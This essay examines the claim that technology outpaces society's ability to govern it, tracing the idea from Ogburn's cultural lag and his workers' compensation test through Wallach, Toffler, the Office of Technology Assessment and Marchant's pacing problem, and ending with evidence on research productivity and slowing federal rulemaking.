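# Runaway innovation: the idea that technology outpaces society's capacity to govern it

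## What does it mean to say that innovation is running away?

Runaway innovation is technological change that happens faster than society's efforts to direct it, or independently of them. People who warn of it argue that inventions spread before legislatures, regulators and courts have worked out how to respond, so nobody effectively steers the result. They have raised this concern about genetic engineering, drones, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1920s, sociologists made a similar argument about factories.

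The risk researcher Andrew Maynard (2015), in *Why we must develop new technologies responsibly*, wrote of the "inherent dangers of runaway innovation" while discussing the World Economic Forum's yearly list of ten emerging technologies. He opened with a power cut in India. At 1 pm on July 31, 2012, an overloaded line tripped in the state of Madhya Pradesh. Other lines failed as the load shifted to them, and by 1:03 the supply was collapsing for an estimated 600 million people. Maynard thought that emerging technologies depend on one another in much the same way. AI affects drones and robots, for example, and advances in computer chips affect AI. Someone who studied each technology separately would miss a failure that spread through all of them.

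His argument has little to do with slow lawmaking. He did not want innovation to stop, because a billion people lacked basic sanitation and he doubted that many such problems could be solved without new technology. A year later, in *Let's ask a different question*, Maynard (2016) asked how risky it would be not to develop emerging technologies.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, came closer to what most people now mean by the phrase. In his book *A Dangerous Master* (June 2015), he calls the problem a "techstorm", an outpouring of discoveries and tools so incessant that it becomes destructive, like rain that never lets up. According to a 2016 review in Issues in Science and Technology, his historical model was the Industrial Revolution, whose benefits came only after a period of child labor, unsafe workplaces and misery for much of the workforce. Wallach wanted innovation to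 go at a "humanly manageable pace", one at which people and governments can still make informed decisions.

In a talk launching his book, transcribed as the Carnegie Council's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), Wendell Wallach predicted that social disruptions, economic and public health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies would "increase dramatically over the next 20 years". He gave three reasons. People rely more and more on complex systems that they little understand. Innovation is accelerating while oversight is weak. And each technology has its own ways of doing harm, from homemade pathogens to cyberattacks. To explain the danger of complexity, he borrowed the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which something goes wrong although nobody has done anything wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he said, three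 components failed at once, and the engineers had planned for each failure but not for the combination.

The prediction is hard to score because Wallach gave no baseline and no figure for "dramatically". In a new preface to *A Dangerous Master*, however, Wallach (2024) assessed some of his own forecasts. He wrote that there was still no clear evidence of a major crisis caused by the release of a genetically modified organism, and admitted that the cost of clean energy had fallen much faster than he had forecast. mRNA vaccines, a new technology, had shortened the one global disaster of the period, the COVID-19 pandemic. This record is more mixed than the word "techstorm" suggests, but it does not refute him, and the 20 years have not run out.

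### Speed, autonomy and irreversibility

Wallach's launch talk contains at least three different complaints. He said that a gap was growing between technologies and their legal and ethical oversight. He said that technology was "moving into the driver's seat" as the main determinant of humanity's future. He also said that a technology can become so embedded in the economy that it is extremely difficult to control. Most writing about runaway innovation switches between these complaints, often within a paragraph, so it helps to name each one.

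To say that innovation is running away can mean three things: that rules arrive late (speed), that nobody is directing the process (autonomy), or that mistakes cannot be undone (irreversibility). Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, though they fit together so well that they sound like one worry. Electricity supply, an everyday technology, provides an example of each.

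A technology can develop faster than the rules for it and still be under people's control. Thomas Edison's company began selling electric light from a central station in New York in 1882, and the United States had no national code for safe wiring until 1897. During those fifteen years, identifiable companies still decided what to install, and a householder with dangerous wiring could have it torn out and replaced.

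The Indian blackout shows autonomy by itself. India had a grid code in force, so nobody was waiting for the law to catch up, and the power came back. Yet for three minutes no person was steering what happened. (This is autonomy on a very small scale. Those who say that technology as a whole steers itself are talking about decades, and a cascade on a grid is at best an analogy for that.)

The British wall socket shows how a technology can become hard to reverse. During the Second World War, a committee designed a new plug and socket for the houses Britain would build afterwards, and the standard came out in 1947. The rule came before the product, and identifiable people chose the design deliberately. A better plug would be of little use today because walls and appliances across the country are built for the old one. This is called entrenchment: a technology becomes hard to change because investment,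 habits and other technologies have come to depend on it, which can happen as easily after a good decision as after a bad one.

Three older terms describe parts of this idea. The sociologist William Ogburn coined "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of the customs and laws that depend on it. The pacing problem, a term associated with the law professor Gary Marchant, is the gap between the speed of technological change and the speed at which law and ethical oversight respond. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in a 1980 book, is that people can change a technology early on, before they know its harms, but by the time they know them, change is slow and costly. The first two terms are about speed, while the Collingridge dilemma is mainly about irreversibility, so even a legislature that could act overnight would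 still face it.

### Who makes the rules, and how

Whether rules are late depends on what counts as a rule, and someone who counts only statutes will find a wider gap than someone who counts every form of governance. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) uses a definition from earlier OECD work by Winickoff (2018), in which technology governance is the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority over how a technology develops, spreads and operates. This includes statutes, agency rules and court decisions, as well as technical standards, professional codes and company policies. A firm that holds back a product because its own safety policy requires it is governing, and so is an insurer that refuses to cover a building with bad wiring.

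Still, statutes, agency rules and court decisions are the forms of governance that people can enforce against those who don't want to comply, and each has its own timetable. The example here is the United States, because so much of the argument about slow law is about American law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes how a bill becomes a statute. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, so the chair picks which ones get attention. If the committee approves a bill, party leaders largely decide whether the full chamber will consider it. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, vote to end it. Both chambers have to pass identical text. The president then has ten days, excluding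 Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress doesn't have to finish work on a bill, and any bill that hasn't become law when the two-year Congress ends dies, so its supporters have to start again.

An agency rule also begins with a statute, since an agency can regulate only where Congress has authorized it to. Within that authority it can act without a new law, and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists new technologies first among the things that may prompt it to do so. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites public comments, typically for 30 to 60 days and sometimes for 180 or more. It must base its decision on the evidence and arguments in the record, not simply on the number of comments for and against. A White House office reviews significant rules before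 the proposal and again before the final version, and each review generally finishes within 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). A significant final rule then takes effect after a further 60 days.

Two reviews of 90 days, 60 days of comments and 60 days of waiting come to about ten months, not counting the time for studies, drafting and replies to the comments. An agency with good cause, such as an emergency, can move faster by issuing a rule that binds at once and taking comments afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that courts can strike down a finished rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority, and that Congress can overturn one by a fast-track resolution. Courts can also speed up rulemaking by ordering an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

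A court can act without a bill or a proposal, but it needs a dispute. Federal courts hear only actual "cases and controversies", as FindLaw's *Justiciability Doctrines* explains. The person suing must have a personal stake, and the dispute must be developed enough to decide and still be live. The Supreme Court took this view as early as 1793, when it declined to give President Washington legal advice about treaties with France, as *Cases and Controversies* recounts. So a judge cannot rule on a new technology merely because it looks worrying. Once a proper case arrives, however, the judge can apply old law to the technology immediately, and when a higher court rules, the lower courts beneath it must follow. In the Carnegie Council talk, Wallach gives the example of the Supreme Court's 2013 decision that naturally occurring human genes could not be patented. People believed at the time that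 patents covered 44 percent of human genes, and the ruling changed the direction of the industry without a new statute.

### What would settle the matter

To support the claim about speed, someone would have to show when a technology came into use, when people learned of a harm, and when an effective rule arrived. Wallach's definition of the pacing problem, quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), leaves out the second date. It measures from "the introduction of a new technology" to the establishment of laws and oversight. A rule that came twenty years after an invention but one year after the first evidence of harm would look very late on that measure, even though most of the delay came before anyone discovered the harm. Wallach also concedes that "there has always been a pacing problem", so his case needs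 evidence that the gap is widening, which a single long delay cannot provide.

Evidence against the claim would include old laws that already covered the new case and rules that preceded the technology, such as the prohibitions on human cloning. It would also include delays that legislators chose. Wallach himself said in the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021) that whenever legislators consider reining in a technology, people tell them that they do not understand it and will undermine innovation. If that is why legislators hold off, the delay is partly the result of persuasion, and a faster procedure would not prevent it.

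Autonomy is harder to test because the claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that nobody is in charge of technology as a whole, although somebody is in charge of each part. This is almost certainly true, but it is equally true of languages and food prices. The strong version is that development would continue even if the people involved wanted it to stop. Good evidence for the strong version would be a case where those with the power to halt a technology tried and failed, or where one party's restraint only shifted the work to another. Wallach offered gene editing as an example. Scientists called for a moratorium on altering human genetic material, and then news came that such work had already begun in China.

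By contrast, different societies have sometimes made different choices about a technology and got different results. Americans largely embraced genetically modified crops, for example, while Europeans largely did not. The OECD's framework for governing new technologies assumes, without trying to prove it, that technology is not "an autonomous agent" and that governance can turn it towards social goals.

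Wallach's later remarks fit poorly with the strong version, that nobody controls innovation. In the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), he complained of "corporate capture", meaning that companies confuse and fund legislators until the companies control what gets regulated. If so, the companies have control. Competition may in turn control what the companies do, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

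The best evidence that innovation is irreversible would be cases in which a society decided to withdraw a technology and could not, or could do so only with ruinous losses. Successful withdrawals are evidence against it. *Riding the Techstorm*, a hostile review of Wallach's book in the magazine Reason, gives the example of the chlorofluorocarbons used as spray-can propellants, which it misidentifies as hydrofluorocarbons. Nobody foresaw that they would damage the ozone layer, so no committee would have blocked them in advance, but governments banned them by treaty once the damage was known. The reviewer concludes that progress works by trial and error.

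The ozone example is fair evidence against the idea that late rules are useless. It shows less about mistakes in general, because manufacturers had other propellants to turn to and the ozone layer can slowly repair itself. It also blurs the difference between reversing a decision and reversing its effects. Factories stopped making the chemicals within years, but the ozone layer needs decades to recover. Collingridge calls the first kind of reversibility corrigibility, meaning how cheaply and quickly people can reverse a decision about a technology if it proves mistaken. Corrigibility is a matter of degree. A decision about spray cans is fairly easy to reverse, one about wall sockets is hard to reverse, and the release of a self-reproducing organism into the wild might be impossible to reverse.

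## Where did the idea come from?

The complaint that rules lag behind technology is older than the computer or the atomic bomb. William Fielding Ogburn, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave the complaint its best-known form in the early 1920s. He already knew something about slow legislation from his doctoral research, which Robert Bannister's *Sociology and Scientism* describes as a statistical study of child labor laws.

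In *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922), Ogburn set out to explain why societies change. He doubted the view, common at the time, that a people's way of life showed how far its minds had evolved, because human bodies had changed little since the last ice age while almost everything people made and did had changed enormously. He looked to inventions instead. An invention, he thought, is mostly a new combination of existing things, so the more a society has, the more it can invent. As the historian Benoît Godin points out in *Innovation Without the Word* (2010), Ogburn compared this growth to compound interest. He therefore expected the trouble he went on to describe to get worse.

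### Ogburn's hypothesis

In Part IV of the book, Ogburn distinguishes two kinds of culture. Material culture consists of physical things such as houses, factories, machines and raw materials. Adaptive culture consists of the customs, laws, beliefs and institutions through which people adjust to those things. Art and much of religion belong to neither kind because they serve other purposes. Ogburn hypothesized that material culture usually changes first, while the adaptive culture that suited the old conditions persists for a time under the new ones. During that time, the two fit each other less well than they did before or will afterwards. He called the delay a lag and the poor fit "maladjustment".

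Ogburn's introductory example is American forestry. When settlers were few and trees were everywhere, it made sense to clear land as fast as possible, and in some places farmers burned the trees and planted between the stumps. The clearing continued even after the population had grown and industry needed timber. Ogburn dated the conservation movement to about 1904 and thought it should have begun some time after the Civil War, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

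He thought most modern changes began on the material side, though he accepted that a change of religion can alter what people build and that a society with enough foresight might prepare its rules in advance. People adopted steam power because it saved labor, not to suit a new morality or form of government, and then cities grew, work left the home and the position of women changed. If inventions went on multiplying, he warned, lags would pile up faster than societies could clear them, until people swept away the old arrangements all at once. He thought "revolution" was probably the word for that, but said his analysis was too rough for a definite prediction.

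### The test: industrial accidents

Ogburn tested the hypothesis in detail only once, on the law about injuries at work. He planned to show that the old law had suited the old conditions but suited the new ones badly, and that a later law suited the new conditions better. He would then calculate the time between the change in conditions and the change in the law.

Before machine industry, he argued, tools were simple, accidents were few, and master and servant knew each other. The common law of negligence worked well enough. It required the person whose carelessness had caused the harm to pay for it, as when somebody let a vicious bull loose and it gored a man.

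A factory or railroad worker who relied on the same law had to sue the employer, who had three defenses. Under "assumption of risk", a worker who took a job accepted its ordinary dangers. Under "contributory negligence", a worker whose own carelessness had played any part in the accident got nothing. Under the "fellow-servant rule", the employer owed nothing if another employee had caused the injury, which was quite likely in a large factory. Some legislatures later weakened these defenses, beginning with Alabama in 1885, but seven states never changed them.

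Injured workers fared poorly even where the law had softened. In a New York study of 902 workers with temporary disabilities, 397 received no compensation and another 304 recovered less than half of what the injury had cost them. Legal expenses took between 10 and 50 percent of what courts awarded. An Ohio commission found an average delay of more than a year.

Workers' compensation laws replaced lawsuits with nearly automatic payments based on the injury. No American state had such a law in force before 1910. Five had one by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920. Ogburn took 1915 as the date when the law caught up, because nearly all the heavily industrial states had adopted these laws by the end of that year.

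The other date, when the need for compensation laws began, was much harder to find because nobody had counted early industrial accidents, so Ogburn estimated them. He took a recent death rate of about one per thousand workers a year and applied it to the 3.5 million men who worked in manufacturing, transport and trade in 1870, which gave 3,500 deaths. He then used the ratios of injuries to deaths in 1917 to estimate about 100,000 disabilities lasting four weeks or more and 350,000 shorter ones. He thought the country already needed compensation laws even if the true figures were half as high. He put the start of the need between 1850 and 1870 and concluded that the lag was "about a half-century", though his dates give a range of 45 to 65 years.

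Ogburn measures the lag from when the harm became large, which is a better method than counting from the invention of a technology, as Wallach's definition of the pacing problem does. But by his own list, the first countries to pass compensation laws did so in the 1880s, so for at least a decade of the half-century he counts against American legislators, no country had such a law. Counting from 1884, the date he gives for the German plan, the lag is about thirty years, which is still a long time, especially for the workers at risk of injury.

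His evidence also shows that accident law changed as industry grew. The earliest cases he cites for the employers' defenses date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, which had fewer than 3,000 miles of railroad in 1840. Judges had quickly adapted the law to the new industry, in the employers' favor. Later, when Maryland, Montana and New York passed early compensation laws, courts struck them down as unconstitutional. "Lag" seems a strange word for this, because much of the delay was a fight that injured workers kept losing.

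Ogburn attributed lags partly to mechanical causes, such as state legislatures that met only every two years, the kind of explanation that Gary Marchant and colleagues took up in a 2011 volume on the pacing problem. But he also wrote that the people who need a reform are often a single class, while society as a whole has to enact it and the wealthier classes may have to pay for it. He thought compensation laws would have come sooner if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury. This is a good explanation, but it has little to do with the speed of technology, since the same workers might have waited just as long if the machines had arrived slowly.

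### What the critics said

In *Social Change* (1924), a review of the book, the social psychologist Floyd Allport objected to how Ogburn wrote about causes. Allport wrote that "Human action is the force; culture the result". He argued that a tool does nothing until somebody has learned to use it, and that when a new practice conflicts with an old one, people's habits are in conflict. In his view, Ogburn's laws of culture, including lag, therefore described social change without explaining it.

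Allport called the lag chapter's treatment of maladjustment brilliant and convincing. Parts of his own review have aged badly because he relied on supposed differences in innate intelligence between races. But his point about causes doesn't depend on them, and the accident case supports it. Saying that the law lagged behind the factory leaves out the judges who wrote the defenses and the employers who used them, and someone who wanted to shorten the delay would need to know about both.

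Another objection concerns the word "maladjustment". To say that a law is late, an analyst has to know what law should exist, and people disagree about that. Ogburn, for example, suggested that American unions were lagging because they organized by craft, when industry-wide unions could stand up better to large corporations. He was open about taking the "labor point of view". An employer who preferred weak unions could see no lag in the same facts.

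Ogburn recognized that his standard for identifying a lag could change. He wrote that once people think of a better arrangement, the existing one will appear to lag, because any improvement takes time to spread. By that reasoning, a good idea alone could create a new lag. He added that many proposed reforms were impractical and that a proposal does not prove a lag. This caution is sensible, but it leaves the analyst to decide which proposals count.

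Ogburn's accident example is less open to this objection than his others. People may disagree about who should pay for a crushed hand and still agree that fewer crushed hands would be better. Between 1906 and 1910, the United States had the highest rate of fatal accidents among the countries for which Ogburn had figures, nearly twice the rate in Germany or in England and Wales. In a group of steel plants, the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, as compensation laws spread and employers began safety campaigns. He conceded that the laws were not the only cause of either difference. Accidents can be counted, though, whereas "adjustment" between the family and modern industry, another of his examples, is very hard to measure.

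Heather Osborne's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, goes further than these critics. She argues that the hypothesis presumes progress and a society whose parts naturally fit together, and that it cannot be measured, falsified or replicated. Her point about falsification is strong, because Ogburn allowed that culture sometimes changes before technology, so a case in which it did would not refute him. In 1957 he restated the definition even more loosely, leaving out technology. In this version, which Godin quotes, a lag occurs when either of two related parts of culture changes earlier or more than the other and they fit less well as a result.

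But "unmeasurable" is too strong. Anyone can check when the states passed their compensation laws, and with better records someone could replace Ogburn's guess about accidents in 1870 with a count. But two researchers who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how much harm makes a law due, and therefore about how long the lag was. The title doesn't follow from these objections either. Long delays between a known harm and an effective law do exist, even if Ogburn's general theory of them is weak.

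### Why it survived

Stephen Alter's thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* (1988) examines how the hypothesis lasted so long. Alter agrees with critics that it was subjective. He argues that it stayed plausible because social scientists wanted to take sides while looking impartial, and it let them present criticism of society as objective measurement. For example, a sociologist who thought employers should pay injured workers could say that the law lagged half a century behind industry, which sounded like a measurement rather than a political opinion. Alter argues that the hypothesis faded only as sociologists lost faith in progress, though it revived briefly when atomic power arrived.

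Ogburn directed the research for *Recent Social Trends* (1933), a survey of American society for President Hoover's committee, and according to Godin he used it to bring the idea of lag into official language. The committee wanted to slow down changes that came too fast, speed up those that trailed behind, and encourage "social invention" to keep pace with mechanical invention. By social inventions Ogburn meant devices such as workers' compensation and proportional representation. During the Depression, people debating whether machines were destroying jobs also made wide use of the concept of lag.

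Some of this official work makes innovation look much less like a runaway process. In 1933 Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan estimated that the median invention took 33 years from its origin to become ready for commerce. Four years later, in a government report on technological trends, Ogburn was hopeful that governments could use such delays, because the interval between an invention's first development and its full use was long enough "to permit time for study and planning". People who quote Ogburn on the slowness of institutions tend to leave out this conclusion.

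Critics often called Ogburn a technological determinist, someone who believes that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. Godin thinks this charge needs qualifying. Ogburn wrote that inventions cause social change, but he also said he was tracing one factor among several, and by the 1940s he was stressing that people have some freedom of choice. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner later took the question of whether technology is autonomous much further than he did.

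Textbooks now present the concept in a simpler form. FSCJ's *Cultural Change*, a reading for introductory sociology students, defines culture lag as the time between the introduction of a new object and its acceptance into the rest of culture. This definition is easier to remember than the original, but it is worse because it measures the lag from the object's introduction and leaves out the harm. Brinkman and Brinkman (1997), in *Cultural lag*, review the arguments for and against the concept and defend its use in policy. They also quote the standard complaint that a theory with "lags" in it can fit virtually any set of facts. That flexibility may also help explain why the concept has lasted.

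### Future shock and the Office of Technology Assessment

The idea reached a mass audience in 1970 with *Future Shock*, a bestseller by the American journalist Alvin Toffler. Toffler credited Ogburn's idea that parts of society change at different speeds, and added a second mismatch, between the speed of change in the world and the speed at which people can adapt to it. He argued that too much change in too short a time disorients people and even makes them physically ill. He also thought that nobody was in charge of much of the new technology. His remedies included screening inventions for their social effects before release and creating a technology ombudsman, a public agency to investigate complaints about irresponsible uses.

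The medical evidence in *Future Shock* came largely from studies which found that people who had been through many recent life changes, such as a divorce or a death in the family, were more likely to fall ill. Those studies may well show that upheaval is bad for people, but they show little about technology, since people have always suffered bereavement. The book added little to Ogburn as an explanation of why governments fail to steer innovation, but it gave the general public a name for the feeling of being left behind.

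Two years later, Congress passed *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The act stated that technology was changing and expanding rapidly, that its effects were increasingly pervasive, and that Congress had no adequate way of learning about them in time. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, would oversee the office. It could study a technology and lay out options, but it could not approve, delay or ban anything.

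Worry about runaway technology partly led to the creation of the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who warned that "the scientific revolution proceeds faster and faster" when he introduced a bill for a congressional science office in August 1963. But most of the speeches it quotes from the following years are about Congress's disadvantage relative to the executive branch. The president had scientists to advise him and Congress did not, so legislators had to take the executive branch's word on expensive programs. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Congress would have had this disadvantage even if technology had been moving slowly.

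The Office of Technology Assessment's own report on copyright and patents, *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986), states that "technological change is now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system". The "system" is intellectual property, so the claim is about one body of law, and the report gives specific reasons for it. Copyright had been fairly easy to enforce when copying a book took an expensive press, because there were only a few printers to watch. By 1986, millions of people had tape recorders and videocassette recorders at home, where nobody could see what they copied. Computer programs fitted badly into a law that separated useful devices from writings. And when several people wrote and rewrote a text over a network, it was hard to say who the author was.

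This is much better evidence than a general feeling that things are moving fast, because it identifies the assumption each technology had broken. The staff also warned that even if Congress acted immediately, it would have to be ready to act again within a decade. But they also described a dispute over home copying. Record companies and film makers wanted stronger enforcement or a charge on blank tapes, makers of recording equipment opposed any such charge, and members of the public wanted to go on copying at home. A faster legislature would still have had to choose a side, as with the injured workers.

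Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. By then it had produced about 750 publications. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* puts its staff at 200, which is small for an office that covered subjects from defense to health care. The main argument for closing it was that it duplicated the work of other bodies, such as the National Academies and Congress's own auditors. Some critics had accused it of bias. Others said that its reports took too long to keep up with legislative decisions, although its job was to give Congress early warning. The complaint is fair in that a study can't inform a vote that has already happened, but it also suggests that Congress can move faster than its advisers when it wants to.

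The closure is weak evidence about whether early warning works, since legislators were always free to ignore the warnings. It does show that they could choose to know less about new technologies without any invention forcing them to. Since 2002 Congress has moved some of the work to its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, which had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. According to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, some conservatives still have doubts about the old office's methods and its "political baggage". In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to bring the OTA back, but the final budget left the money out. Congress had never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still existed in law and needed only an appropriation, a board and a staff to reopen.

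## Why would law change more slowly than technology?

In 2011 Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that law in general was falling further behind technology. He quoted the Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 warning about copyright and patents as an early sign of this.

Marchant argued that technology is developing at an accelerating rate, while legislators write statutes as if the world were going to stay the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. He said this leaves some technologies under rules that no longer make sense and others under no meaningful rules at all. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would halt technologies with economic or military value, so he concluded that legal systems had to become more adaptable.

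### Marchant's evidence

Marchant collected growth figures to show that technology was accelerating. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years for two and a half centuries. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. He also relied on Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Moore first put the interval at one year and lengthened it in the 1970s.

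Marchant gives the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act as an example of a statute written for a static world. Several earlier attempts to make states meet air-quality standards had failed, so Congress set requirements that grew more burdensome the further a state was from meeting the ozone limit. That limit was then 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the limit every five years, and in 1997 the agency changed both its level and how it was measured. The graduated requirements no longer matched the limit, and much litigation followed.

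The Delaney Clause caused trouble for much longer. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or test animals. At the time, people thought carcinogens were rare and that manufacturers could keep them out of food altogether. Researchers soon found that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive contained traces of something potentially carcinogenic. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but courts repeatedly ruled that only Congress could change the clause. Congress did so in 1996.

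In 2001, a federal appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case had to judge what the company had done six years earlier. The judges wrote that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry" and that by the time a court could decide who was liable, the companies, products and market would probably have changed dramatically.

Marchant thought delays were built into legislatures, agencies and courts. A legislature can deal with only a few of the issues before it, often acts only after a disaster, and may not return to the subject for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend their rules. Courts follow precedent to keep the law stable, and a case can take years to get from filing to final appeal.

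His three cases are good evidence that law can be rigid, but only the Microsoft case involves a fast-moving technology. The ozone case involves a change in the ozone limit, which is itself a legal rule. The Delaney Clause went out of date because scientists learned more about cancer. It also forbade too much, whereas the usual complaint about runaway innovation is that law forbids too little. Agencies tried to correct the clause sooner than the courts would allow.

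Marchant also quoted more than a dozen experts on nanotechnology, genetics and the internet who said that the law in their field was not keeping up. This shows that the impression is common among well-informed people, but it doesn't measure how far the law lags behind. He accepted that slow law can be useful. He thought, for example, that it was still too early to regulate nanotechnology, and that juries had decided lawsuits over silicone breast implants before anyone had adequate data on their safety.

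### How much changes during a six-year case?

Simple arithmetic shows why the Microsoft judges were worried. If a technology's capability doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a proceeding of *T* years. During a six-year case, a technology whose capability doubles every two years becomes eight times as capable, and one whose capability doubles every year becomes 64 times as capable. If the judges could finish in three years, the 64 would fall to 8.

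The same formula exposes a weakness in Marchant's argument. As long as the doubling time and the length of the case both stay the same, the factor stays the same too. A six-year case about a technology that doubles every two years would have ended with an eightfold change in 1980, and it would do so today. That is a large gap but not a growing one. For the gap to grow in this sense, either the doubling time has to shorten or the proceedings have to lengthen. (Someone could reply that eight times a large number is a bigger addition than eight times a small one. That is true, but then the reply needs a reason why additions matter to the law more than multiples do.)

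The arithmetic also doesn't establish the conclusion, because greater capability doesn't by itself require new rules. A law against fraud applies in the same way however many transistors the fraudster's computer has. The central question in the Microsoft case was whether a company with a monopoly had unlawfully kept out its competitors. The appeals court largely upheld the finding that it had, under a statute passed in 1890. But the delay did weaken the remedy, because Netscape, the rival browser at the center of the case, had lost most of its market by then, and no ruling could restore the competition that existed in 1995.

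Technical improvements matter to the law when they let people do something new, or make something rare so cheap that it becomes common, as home taping did with copying copyrighted works. These changes don't follow at a predictable rate from technical progress. A chip could improve 64-fold without anybody needing a new statute, while a small improvement in a genetic test might let employers screen their applicants. Exponential growth in transistor counts therefore doesn't show how fast legal problems are growing, and nobody seems to have measured that.

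### Are inventions coming faster?

Marchant's growth figures mix measures of results, such as the number of transistors on a chip, with measures of effort, such as the number of engineers in the United States, which he said had doubled about every ten years.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher generates. Across the industries, products and firms they studied, the number of researchers rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. The doubling of chip density that Moore described now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the doubling time has stayed about the same, each researcher contributes about one-eighteenth as much, so research productivity has halved about every ten years.

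Chips kept improving at a remarkable rate because companies kept putting more people to work on them. Ogburn had compared the growth of invention to compound interest, with each invention making the next ones easier. Bloom and colleagues' evidence undermines that comparison. It suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that a steady pace of improvement depends on someone agreeing to pay for more and more researchers.

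Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, accepts the result given how the calculation was set up but questions the choice of benchmark. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 is the same percentage gain as going from 2 billion to 4 billion, but the second adds a million times as many transistors, and by that measure today's researchers look extremely productive. The figures also date from before AI systems did much research. If such systems can replace researchers, the research workforce could grow far faster than universities can train people.

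The evidence supports rapid technological change better than it supports acceleration, at least up to 2020. Marchant's argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that institutions are slowing, because longer proceedings would widen the gap even if technology advanced at a steady pace.

### Is rulemaking slowing down?

The best-known version of that claim is that federal agencies make rules more slowly as legal and analytical requirements accumulate, a slowdown known as ossification. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, described agency rulemaking as "ossified" at a conference at Duke University in 1990. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, set out the theory in an influential article two years later.

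McGarity put most of the blame on judges. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to give only a "concise general" statement of a rule's basis and purpose. From about 1970, however, the federal appeals court in Washington began taking what it called a "hard look" at new rules. Judges wanted detailed explanations, evidence that the agency had considered alternatives, and strong reasons for any change of policy. An agency that expected a lawsuit had to assemble an enormous record before it could finish a rule. Presidents added their own reviews of costs and benefits. The law professor Richard Pierce argued that an agency facing five to ten years of work, followed by even odds of losing in court, would write few rules.

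If this were generally true, agencies after the mid-1970s should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for all three effects at the US Department of the Interior, which manages public lands and wildlife. They traced 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final ones from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after.

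On average, the department issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period than in the earlier one. Most of its agencies issued more, although the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the National Park Service issued fewer. Output seemed to follow what Congress wanted. Rulemaking at the Fish and Wildlife Service rose by over 170 percent after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it the job of deciding which species to protect. The department also finished about the same share of its proposals in both periods, nearly 89 percent in the earlier one and nearly 88 percent in the later one.

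But the rules did take longer. Up to 1975, the department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and about 90 percent within a year. After 1975, it finished only about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and reaching 90 percent took roughly two years. Yackee and Yackee don't find this alarming. Only seventeen rules took five years or more. The later rules also had better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now answered the public's comments. In a typical rule from 1959, the agency said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

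Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for ossification as a serious or widespread problem is mixed and fairly weak. That seems right if the question is whether rulemaking has become too cumbersome to work. For the pacing problem, though, the delay matters most, and a study critical of the ossification thesis found that the last stage of rulemaking took about twice as long as it used to. The extra time may well have produced better rules, but the technology would have kept changing in the meantime.

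Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study left out the time before a proposal is published, when an agency may spend years preparing it. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules, led by the law professor Wendy Wagner, in which preparation took four years on average and the period after publication took a year and a half. Applying that ratio to the Interior Department, he suggests that most of its rules took six to eight years. This is a bold extrapolation, because the EPA rules were technical standards for toxic air pollution and many of the Interior Department's rules were much simpler. His estimate also assumes that the period after publication lasted two years, but for most of the later rules it lasted less than one. If one year is used instead, the same ratio gives a total of less than four years.

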